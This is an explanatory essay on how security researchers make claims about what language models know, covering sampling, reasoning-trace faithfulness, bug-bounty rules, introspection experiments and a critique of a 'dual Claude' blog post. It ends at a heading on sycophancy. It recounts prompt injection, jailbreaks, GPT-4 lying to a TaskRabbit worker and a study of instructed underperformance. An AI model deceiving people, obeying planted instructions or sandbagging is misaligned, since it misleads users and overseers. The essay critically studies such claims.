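# How security-industry research shapes beliefs about what language models know and think

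## How security firms study language models

Security researchers probe chatbots, and the products that companies build on them, for behaviour their makers did not intend. Some work for established security companies or for start-ups that sell protection for AI products, while others are freelancers who collect the rewards that software companies pay for reported flaws. Most of their findings are ordinary security problems, such as leaked customer data, hijacked accounts and failed safeguards. But write-ups sometimes also make cognitive claims, which are statements about what a model knows, believes, wants, notices or understands, rather than about its output. For example, a firm may report that a model revealed its own architecture or lost confidence in itself under pressure. Judging such claims takes some knowledge of how models generate text and of what the security industry accepts as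 proof.

### How a chat model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Engineers call the picking step sampling, and it is partly random. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, about three in ten people who ask the same question will get a "no". A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

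Even at temperature zero, where a language model always picks the most likely next token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and his colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Once the team had rewritten the arithmetic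 so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, but if the question were about the model's instructions, an equally small difference could determine whether it answers "I have no hidden instructions" or "I can't discuss my instructions".

The user also sees only part of the text that the model works from. Before the conversation begins, the operator (the business running the product) usually adds a system prompt, which contains instructions such as what name the model should use, what subjects it should avoid, and sometimes that it should keep the instructions private. The model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one sequence of tokens, so what a chatbot says about itself may restate what the operator wrote. A researcher who tests a public chatbot is testing the model together with instructions she usually cannot see, so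 the results may not hold for the same model in another product.

Tool calls add another source of text to the model's input. A chat model of this kind produces only tokens, so to search the web or run a program, it writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. That result can include web pages or e-mails written by other people, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection.

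Many current models also write a reasoning trace, working text that comes before the answer. It reads like a transcript of thought, and people quote it as one, but it may not reflect what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states formally that a trace is faithful only if the prompt's influence on the answer runs through it (prompt → trace → answer). If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the trace can look plausible, and even agree with the answer, without representing the computation behind it.

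One way to look for the shortcut is to slip a hint about the right answer into a question, see whether the model switches to the hinted answer, and then check whether the trace mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this with reasoning models in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the share of traces that mentioned the hint as under 20%. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, gives it as 20–30%, but a later passage gives 20–30% as the share that *failed* to mention the hint. By either of the first two figures, most traces left out something that had changed the answer. Traces can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that they tend to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without them, though it also cites work in which a model kept writing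 long after it had settled on its answer.

### Where findings appear and who checks them

Security findings about language models mostly reach the public through company blog posts, bug-bounty write-ups, reports or preprints from start-ups, and exclusives that companies give to newspapers.

A security firm can publish a blog post without anyone outside the company approving it. Colleagues may have checked it thoroughly or hardly at all, and readers usually can't tell which. Other AI researchers also publish this way. When Summerfield and colleagues reviewed research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, they found much of it in blog posts and social media threads. As far as they could tell, none of the primary studies they had cited as evidence for scheming had yet passed formal peer review.

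Bug-bounty reports get the most systematic check of the four, but a narrow one. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws that fall within stated rules. Many companies run theirs through the platform HackerOne. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* ask for reproducible steps or a working proof of concept, and every report starts out private. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, from the software company's staff handbook, describes the usual sequence. HackerOne staff sort the incoming reports, a GitLab engineer confirms that the flaw is real and scores its severity, the company fixes it, and publication may follow after 90 days. This is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected company privately and giving it time to act before publishing. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects. Other settings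 let the company refuse, so outsiders can read only a selection of the reports.

The company's engineers check whether the flaw is real and within the rules, which exclude much of the material behind claims about model cognition. Google (2023) excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse), and accepted an extracted system prompt only if it held sensitive information. Its newer AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though attacks that alter a victim's account or leak data still count. OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty. A payout is therefore good evidence that an attack worked, but not for anything the write-up adds about the model's state of mind, which nobody at the company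 had a reason to examine.

A start-up can publish a report on its own website with no outside screening. If it posts the report as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, the report gets some screening. The main preprint server for computer science is arXiv, whose volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards but do not referee it. arXiv tightened its screening in 2026. First-time posters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026), and authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, face a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). These rules should catch fakes, but they don't require anyone to check whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

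When a newspaper runs an exclusive, the reporter and editor decide how to check the claims. They can call outside experts, but they will rarely rerun the tests. Details can also get lost as a story is repeated. In one much-repeated story, which began in OpenAI's own published account of testing GPT-4 and later reached the *New York Times*, the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) and lied to the worker about being blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a human researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, which could not browse itself. People seldom mention either fact when they repeat the story. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much prompting the lie took.

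### Proof by demonstration

The security industry's idea of proof comes from its disputes with software companies. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how the hackers of the 1990s became employable experts, partly by publishing flaws openly. Vendors often ignored private reports, and an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, describes researchers releasing working attack code to pressure them into fixing the flaws. In the best-remembered case, from about 1995, a Microsoft spokesperson dismissed a flaw as "theoretical", and the hacker group L0pht responded by writing an attack that worked. Their slogan became "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* (2017) reconstructed the story from the people involved, who no longer agreed on which flaw it was.

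For ordinary software, this is a sensible standard. HackerOne's *Quality Reports* gives the example of a website that lets a user save a script in a profile field, which then runs in the browser of anyone who opens the profile. Anyone who follows the numbered steps can make this happen. Nobody needs to know how often it works, because an attacker needs only one way in. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that it is secure.

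Some of this carries over to language models. A chatbot that prints a stranger's card number even once has a flaw, however unlikely that output was. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept this use of attacks as an "existence proof", but they object to judging a system's safety by success counts that don't measure it.

A tester who tries enough times can find almost any output that has a small probability. If an output has probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For an output that turns up once in a hundred tries, 392 attempts (the number in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined) give a 98% chance of at least one hit. The attempts can also be spread across many people. If thirty bug hunters each put the same question to a chatbot ten times, there is a 95% chance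 that at least one of them gets the one-in-a-hundred reply and has something to publish.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests how much repeating a request can raise the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded under a stated rule. An earlier team had sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, once each and without a jailbreak, and measured a rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, counted it as a success if any of the 50 answers complied, and got 83%. The two teams scored the answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap probably comes from repeating the requests.

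Even an accurately reported rate depends on who or what scores the outputs. Researchers often have thousands of outputs to read, so they use a model judge, a language model that does the scoring in place of human readers. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each misbehave exactly half the time and the judge scores 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge's mistakes overstate misbehavior in one system and understate it in the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

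A claim about what a model tends to do needs a rate, because a demonstration shows only that an output is possible. Summerfield and colleagues make the same distinction between capability (what a system can do) and propensity (what it is inclined to do). They compare a single striking output to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which might be cheating or a mistake. Only a pattern of such calls would show which. Their main parallel is the attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the anecdote became famous. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. A researcher who spends an evening coaxing a chatbot towards a confession can cue its answers in much the same way.

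Parts of the industry require evidence that an attack works repeatedly. To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, for example, an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent through planted text must work at least 50% of the time.

### Output, mechanism and mind

A high rate still doesn't establish a mental trait. In an invented example, a researcher asks a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot whether it has instructions it isn't allowed to share. It replies, "Yes. I am hiding a list of nine rules from you." She posts a screenshot, and a news site runs it under the headline "Chatbot admits to hiding secret rules", so three different claims are now circulating.

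An authentic screenshot is enough to support the claim about output, which is that the chatbot produced this sentence. A full transcript would be better because it would show whether the researcher had brought up secret rules herself. A count of how often the chatbot produced the sentence, such as in 14 of 100 fresh conversations, would be better still.

The claim about mechanism concerns where the sentence came from. The shop's system prompt may contain nine rules and an order to keep them private. The sentence may instead be a confabulation, a fluent and plausible account with no basis in fact, which the wording of the question made likely. A tool call might also have fetched a web page about chatbots with secret rules. The shop could settle much of this by reading its own system prompt. An outsider could ask for the list in many fresh conversations and compare the results. Nine rules that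 come back word for word each time suggest a real text, though possibly one memorised in training, while a new list every time suggests invention. Someone who controls the system prompt could run a cleaner test by cutting the nine rules to four and checking whether the number in the reply changes to match.

The headline's "admits" and "hiding" make a cognitive claim, that the chatbot knows about the rules and wants to keep them from the customer. Neither the screenshot nor the nine real rules would establish this. If the system prompt orders the model to keep the rules private, a reply that withholds them is what we would expect from a model following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues make the same objection to a study in which researchers told a model to answer certain questions wrongly and then reported that it could strategically underperform. They also say that a claim of deception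 requires evidence that the system represents the facts accurately while stating something false.

To claim that the furniture chatbot "wants" something, researchers would need to show that its behaviour persists after the order to keep quiet is removed, and compare that behaviour with a control. To claim that it "knows" something, in the sense of reporting on its own inner state, they would need evidence of introspection. The report would have to be accurate because that state caused it, not because the model inferred or guessed it. Showing this takes controlled tests, which a conversation with the shop's chatbot can't provide.

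## Controlled tests of whether models can introspect

To check a model's report about its inner state, a researcher has to know what that state is. This is possible with language models because anyone who has a model's files can record its activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the model's account of itself changes too. Those who have tried this disagree about the results, partly because they disagree about what should count as introspection.

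### What a self-report has to show

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. A report can easily meet the first condition without the second. Jack Lindsey gives an example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A chatbot that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is correct, but it learned to say so in training and would say it without examining anything.

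Researchers disagree about whether a model's report about itself must also draw on something that an outside observer lacks. Comșa and Shanahan argue that it need not in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The six-step account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do, and they attributed the whole account to imitation of human writers. They were more impressed by answers about the model's sampling temperature, which can differ from one conversation to the next, so a model can't have learned it in training. When the temperature was set low, Gemini answered that it was probably low because its recent replies had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature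 shaped the replies that Gemini based its answer on.

They add that people may know their own minds in much the same way, by guessing about themselves as they do about others. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in a 1977 review. Participants explained which words had influenced their answers. Strangers' guesses closely matched those explanations but did not match the real influences at all.

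Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He can now say correctly whether he has a fever, and his body temperature helped cause the answer, but few people would call this introspection. On their definition, a model introspects only if it has privileged self-access, meaning that it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

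They also reran the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, plain or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, even when the real setting was the opposite. In a second experiment, the models judged each other's sentences as well as their own. They were no more accurate on their own sentences, and did no better than chance. The temperature case therefore looks weak even on the looser definition, because the wording of the request affected the models' judgments far more than the temperature did.

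Although the disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, anyone weighing a claim about a chatbot has good reason to prefer the stricter condition. If a second model or a patient reader could reach the same answer from the transcript, the chatbot's self-report adds no information.

### Models' reports about their own grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for privileged access where the right answer is easy to measure. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's own preference between the two as the difference in log probability, log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2). They then asked the model directly which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, using eight different wordings, and measured how strongly it favoured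 each answer.

If a model has access to its own preferences, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But any two competent models will agree that "the cats sleeps" is wrong, so some match between them is inevitable. A fair test therefore compares the model with a very similar one, such as the same design trained again from a different random start. The team tested 21 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and based the main analysis on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed.

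The models did well on the grammar by both methods, so they had understood the questions. But the correlation between a model's stated judgements and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25, and the models predicted their own probabilities no better than those of a twin model. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result for Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The researchers say that larger closed models might do better, but they could not test most commercial models because the companies don't expose the probabilities.

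The main earlier evidence for introspection came from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and each model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that this comparison didn't control for how similar the two models were to begin with. Binder and colleagues also found that the trained models had no advantage in predicting when a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, which is the sort of self-knowledge a security tester might hope for.

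Another positive result has held up less well. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a simple classifier could do this just as well from the input words alone. When they derived the dividing line between the groups from randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer tracked the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

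### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, avoids this problem by using concept injection, which plants a state in the model that appears nowhere in the text. For example, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded one layer's activations just before the reply began. He did the same for other words and subtracted their average from the activations for "bread". The result is a list of numbers, a vector *v*, that represents what is particular to bread. In a separate conversation that never mentions bread, he added the vector to the same layer's activations *h* at a chosen strength α, so that *h* became *h* + α*v*.

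In that conversation, the model is told that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials will have an injection while others are controls. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the reply. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the report before using the word. The report had to come first because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

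Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the nine released Claude models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength. The rate was lower at other settings. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, the released models never reported a thought, though a true false-positive rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

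Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations. To check whether injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. To check whether the model was claiming a detection just so it could talk about the injected concept, he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate barely changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

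Most trials still failed. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied having an injected thought and went on, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even for the successful trials, Lindsey vouches only that the model detected the injected thought and named the concept. Opus 4.1 also described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment cannot show whether that description was accurate or an embellishment.

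In another experiment, he forced an out-of-place word, again "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. But if he had injected the bread vector before the word appeared, it tended to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. Injecting a random concept, or injecting bread only after the word had appeared, did not have this effect. So the model's answer depended on an earlier internal state, as introspection requires, even though the model invented its explanation.

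Anthropic was testing its own product. Outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, so they could not rerun the test on Claude and have had to use open-weight models.

### What happened on open-weight models

The most thorough outside replication is *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models. Both models often reported an injection when there was one and never reported one in the control trials, though there were only 30 controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

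Macar, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern at lower rates in Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). Their study is not an independent check, since they worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, with Lindsey as an adviser.

| Model | Tested by | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
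| Qwen3-235B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, mild injection | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The rates are only roughly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled replies and averaged over several strengths, for instance.

When Qwen reported an injected thought but named the wrong one, it named "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. If the models could partly read the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the reply, while right ones could take around 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without identifying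 what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it does so later because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept.

Their controls were stricter than Lindsey's, and the models did worse on them. Under injection, Qwen rarely answered "yes" to plain factual questions whose answer is no. But when they kept the experiment's format and changed the claim, Qwen reported at one setting that it felt it had hands (29% of trials) and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). Both rates were below the rate for injected thoughts at that setting, so some real signal probably remains, but a good part of the raw detection rate reflects a tendency to agree with strange claims in this format.

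They also tested whether the model has direct access to its state or infers the answer. They injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether *another* model had been tampered with. In some layers, Qwen reported far more injections for itself than for the other model, and in an early version of the paper they took this gap as evidence of direct access. They then noticed that the question about the other model used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself with a prompt of the same length, the high rate disappeared. A short question about another model brought back some of the gap, but they write that they have lost confidence that it shows direct access.

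Singh and colleagues raise a related doubt about Lindsey's design. "Someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which one the model detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injected thoughts on these trials. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance at distinguishing manipulated text from injected thoughts, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

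Singh and colleagues concede that a true self-monitor could notice a strange state without knowing where it came from, but they argue that a crude alarm could do the same. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would pass Lindsey's test, and nobody would say that it introspects. Lederman and Mahowald look at much the same behaviour and do call it introspection, arguing that human introspection may also consist of a vague signal with a story added afterwards. I suspect that counting more correct answers won't settle this, because both sides predict the same answers.

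Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's ability to detect injected concepts to two sets of internal features. One set produces "no" by default. The other suppresses that default when an injection disturbs the activations in any of many directions. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Models trained only on raw text don't have this circuit. At that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The ability appeared in later training, when developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. The circuit is more than a general bias towards "yes", but whether it is more than an elaborate anomaly detector remains open.

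Even the basic effect tends to vanish in smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in the small models it covers to a bias towards answering "yes", which also appeared on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), by Emilio Ferrara, reports that Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer about whether anything had changed on every usable trial. The confidence attached to that answer did drop when there had been a change, so the model had some information about the change that did not alter its answer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, but the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. Training could teach the model to name the state without error,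 so a missing signal does not explain the failure.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, describes the results on privileged access as "mixed", which seems fair. Several large models can report a planted disturbance more often than chance, but they do so unreliably and with little grasp of its content. Lindsey's figures stop at Opus 4.1, and newer Claude models have since surpassed it. These may well do better, since the two most capable models in his study scored highest, but capability predicted scores poorly among the other seven.

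One promising line of work looks inside the model for signs that a self-report is genuine. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices according to hidden preferences. Models that later described those preferences accurately relied on more similar internal components for choosing and describing than models whose descriptions were wrong. So far the method works in a restricted setting, and it needs access to the model's internals.

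### What asking a model can establish

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a security tester who questions a chatbot hasn't planted the state she is asking about, and she usually has no controls. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a variant in which Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up. It answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with an injection, but only two of the 50 replies given after an injection showed any sign of recognising what had been injected.

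A "yes" at those rates is weak evidence. If a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that something unusual is going on inside a chatbot, a "yes" raises it to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.20), or about 19%. A "no" is also weak evidence. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while its false positive rate rose only from zero to 7%. Training had apparently taught Gemma to deny having inner states even when it could have reported one.

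Getting the same answer many times is weaker evidence of introspection than it might seem. Qwen named "apple" in more than 3,500 trials, although no one had injected "apple" in any of them. A tester who sees the same surprising claim in every conversation may have found a fact about the model, or only an answer the model tends to give whether or not it is true. One check is to ask a different model the same question. If that model gives a similar account of itself, the account probably comes from what both models learned about how AI systems describe themselves.

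A chatbot needs no introspection to copy out its system prompt, so these experiments don't cast doubt on its ability to do so. Claims about a model's architecture, such as the "dual Claude" report from the security firm SpecterOps, are harder to support. The experiments didn't test whether a model can detect its own design, and a tester can't change a closed model's design to see whether its answer changes too. Even if a model describes its design correctly, it may have learned the description in training, as when a chatbot calls itself a transformer.

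## SpecterOps and the "dual Claude" report

*Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* is a blog post by Max Andreacchi, a consultant at the security firm SpecterOps, which published it on 11 March 2026. It describes conversations he had with Claude in the summer of 2025, beginning one evening after DEF CON, a hacker conference held that August. He asked Claude about itself, and Claude told him about a JavaScript function called window.claude.complete. When Claude ran it, the function returned text from what seemed to be a second Claude. Andreacchi named the two "Claude 1" and "Claude 2" and called the result a "possible disclosure" of Claude's internal architecture.

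The function was real, and it reached another run of a Claude model. But Anthropic had announced the feature about six weeks before DEF CON, as a way to put Claude inside small web apps. Andreacchi also describes what Claude 2 believed, what it was aware of and whether it wanted to collaborate. His evidence for these claims is much weaker.

### How the conversations went

Andreacchi first tested whether Claude would disclose the public IP address of the machines it ran on, and he reports that it did. His text doesn't explain where Claude got the address. If Claude found it by running code, the address may have been Andreacchi's own. Willison (2025) reports in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* that Claude's code tool at the time ran JavaScript in the user's browser.

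He then made what he calls an "empathetic" remark about Claude's lack of insight into itself. Claude replied that when it wrote text in a certain format, "external actions" happened and results came back, though it couldn't see how. That is a fair description of a tool call, and also the kind of answer Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps on a page called *System prompts*. In the one for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from that August, the company asks Claude to answer questions about its feelings by describing what anyone can observe about how it works.

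When Andreacchi asked for more, Claude described an "analysis tool", a JavaScript console in a "browser-like environment". He had it run code and look at the error traces, because these often reveal how a system is built. The traces showed ordinary JavaScript error handling in a locked-down browser. Claude also named window.claude.complete. Andreacchi saw a chance to "laterally move", security jargon for getting from one system into another.

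After some encouragement from Andreacchi, which he calls "manipulative magic", Claude 1 produced a profile of Claude 2. Claude 2 was running Claude Sonnet 4, had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and had no tools or network access. Claude 1 called it an "optional specialized reasoning engine". He later had Claude 1 ask Claude 2 where it thought its replies went and whether it could reach other Claudes. In the final tests, Claude 1 told Claude 2 about itself and proposed working together.

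### What Anthropic had already released

On 25 June 2025, Anthropic announced that artifacts, the small web apps that Claude builds for users, could now send prompts to Claude. Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* describes the connection as a text-only API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Its examples of early users' projects include workflows that "orchestrate multiple Claude calls".

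Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the function, but the programmer Simon Willison identified it the same day as window.claude.complete. In *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude*, Willison (2025) explained that it takes text and returns text, can't handle earlier exchanges, and also works in the analysis tool. A day later, Willison (2025) wrote that the function had got "a bunch of buzz" and that Google's Gemini had offered something similar since May. His first app with it was a translator, which he used to turn "Tell me some fun facts about pelicans" into Spanish. The Claude that translated the sentence was a "Claude 2" in the same sense as Andreacchi's.

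Willison also posted Claude's instructions for the function on GitHub, under the username simonw. They explain that Claude can use it for "sub-Claude orchestration" and that Claude "has no memory between completions". They recommend testing prompts in the analysis tool first to see how "sub-Claudes" respond, and mention that users may call the feature "Claudeception". *The Analysis Tool Documentation* (simonw, 2024), an earlier set of instructions he posted, covers the rest of what Claude described. The tool is "a JavaScript REPL" in a browser, and Claude receives its logged output and any error trace. The instructions tell Claude to avoid the word "REPL" with users, since they may not be technical.

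So Claude probably read most of its "disclosures" from text in front of it, which would not count as introspection under any definition in the debate. This is somewhat uncertain because Willison's copies date from October 2024 and June 2025, and the instructions may have changed by August. On 31 July, Anthropic changed how artifacts call Claude. But Andreacchi's own tests suggest the function still worked in the analysis tool, and Claude's descriptions closely match the older instructions.

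Andreacchi checked Anthropic's documentation and lists several things Anthropic did not explicitly disclose there, including the "dual-Claude architecture" and the communication system between the two instances. But later in the post he writes that Anthropic had publicly disclosed window.claude.complete in its documentation, and that function was the communication system.

Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion. It publishes Claude's system prompts without the tool descriptions, which Willison (2025) called a big disappointment in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. He was still asking Claude for its tool list when he wrote *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A researcher who read only Anthropic's official pages could easily have thought they had found something hidden.

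### What the code established

The strongest evidence in the post comes from code that Claude ran, because the browser produced the results and the model couldn't choose them. But a model can make up a result in its prose, so a reader has to look for the tool's logged output.

Claude 2's replies need more care, because a logged reply proves only that the function returned those words, not that they are true. The post also often gives Claude 1's conclusions about Claude 2 instead of Claude 2's replies, which adds another step at which a model could have embellished.

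| Finding in the post | What it rests on | Plainer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs in a restricted browser and returns error traces | Executed code | This is how the analysis tool worked |
| window.claude.complete exists and returns text | Executed code | Anthropic released it in June 2025 |
| Claude 2 remembers nothing between calls | Claude's account of the calls | Each call starts afresh |
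| Claude 2 has no tools and can't run code | Claude's account of the calls | The function handles only text |
| Claude 2 is Sonnet 4, with a January 2025 cutoff | Claude's statements | Sonnet 4's system prompt contains both details |
| Claude 2 believes a person is writing to it through an app | Claude's statements | The system prompt describes such a conversation |
| Claude 2 is a "specialized reasoning engine" | Claude 1's statement | Claude 1 gave an ordinary model call a grand name |
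| Claude 2 is open to collaboration | Answers to leading questions | Claude was being agreeable |

### "Claude 2" as an ordinary call to a model

In an ordinary API call, a program sends a prompt to a server, which runs a model on it and returns the text. Engineers call this stateless because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Andreacchi reports three things we would expect if Claude 2 was just such a call: it had no memory of earlier questions unless Claude 1 sent them again; it had no tools, so any function call it wrote remained text; and it tended to assume that a person was writing, as in most chats.

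The details that look most like inside information also match the prompt that Anthropic published for Sonnet 4. That prompt gives the end of January 2025 as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", mentions a "web-based, mobile, or desktop chat interface" and closes with "Claude is now being connected with a person." Andreacchi reports that Claude 2 believed it was talking to a human through a web, mobile or desktop app.

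The January date is a clue to its source because, as Willison noticed, Anthropic's comparison table put the end of Sonnet 4's training data in March 2025. A model might arrive at January by examining what it learned, since it could have learned little about the final months, but a Claude model more likely copied the date from the prompt.

It isn't clear which Claude did the copying. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its apps, not its API, and when Willison asked Opus 4 through the API what model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. window.claude.complete may have sent a system prompt with each call, or Claude 1 may have taken the details from its own prompt and put them into its questions or its summary. Neither possibility requires a hidden component, and the full text of each call would show which one occurred.

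There were two Claudes in the sense that one run of a model started another, but the word "architecture" suggests a permanent part of the system that helps produce Claude's ordinary answers. Claude 1 had described Claude 2 as optional, and Andreacchi reports that it was used only when Claude 1 called the function. His wording is inconsistent about how certain the finding is. He writes of a "possible disclosure" in the opening summary but uses "Phenomenon" in the title, and in the list of undocumented features he treats "the dual-Claude architecture" as established.

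He also calls the model he was talking to "Sonnet 4.1", which appears to be a mistake. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.1 lists the Claude 4 family at that time as Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If he was using Opus 4.1, his two Claudes were different models.

If Andreacchi was using Sonnet 4, the two Claudes were probably the same model given different text. Claude 1, which apparently had instructions about the function, described a second Claude. Claude 2 apparently had no such instructions, and when Claude 1 asked whether it could reach other Claudes, it said it had no way to. This would suggest that each based its account of itself on the text it received. Andreacchi instead lists what Claude 2 lacked "awareness" of, including "any hidden capabilities it may possess", but Claude 2 may not have mentioned any because it had none.

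### Sycophancy and false self-description

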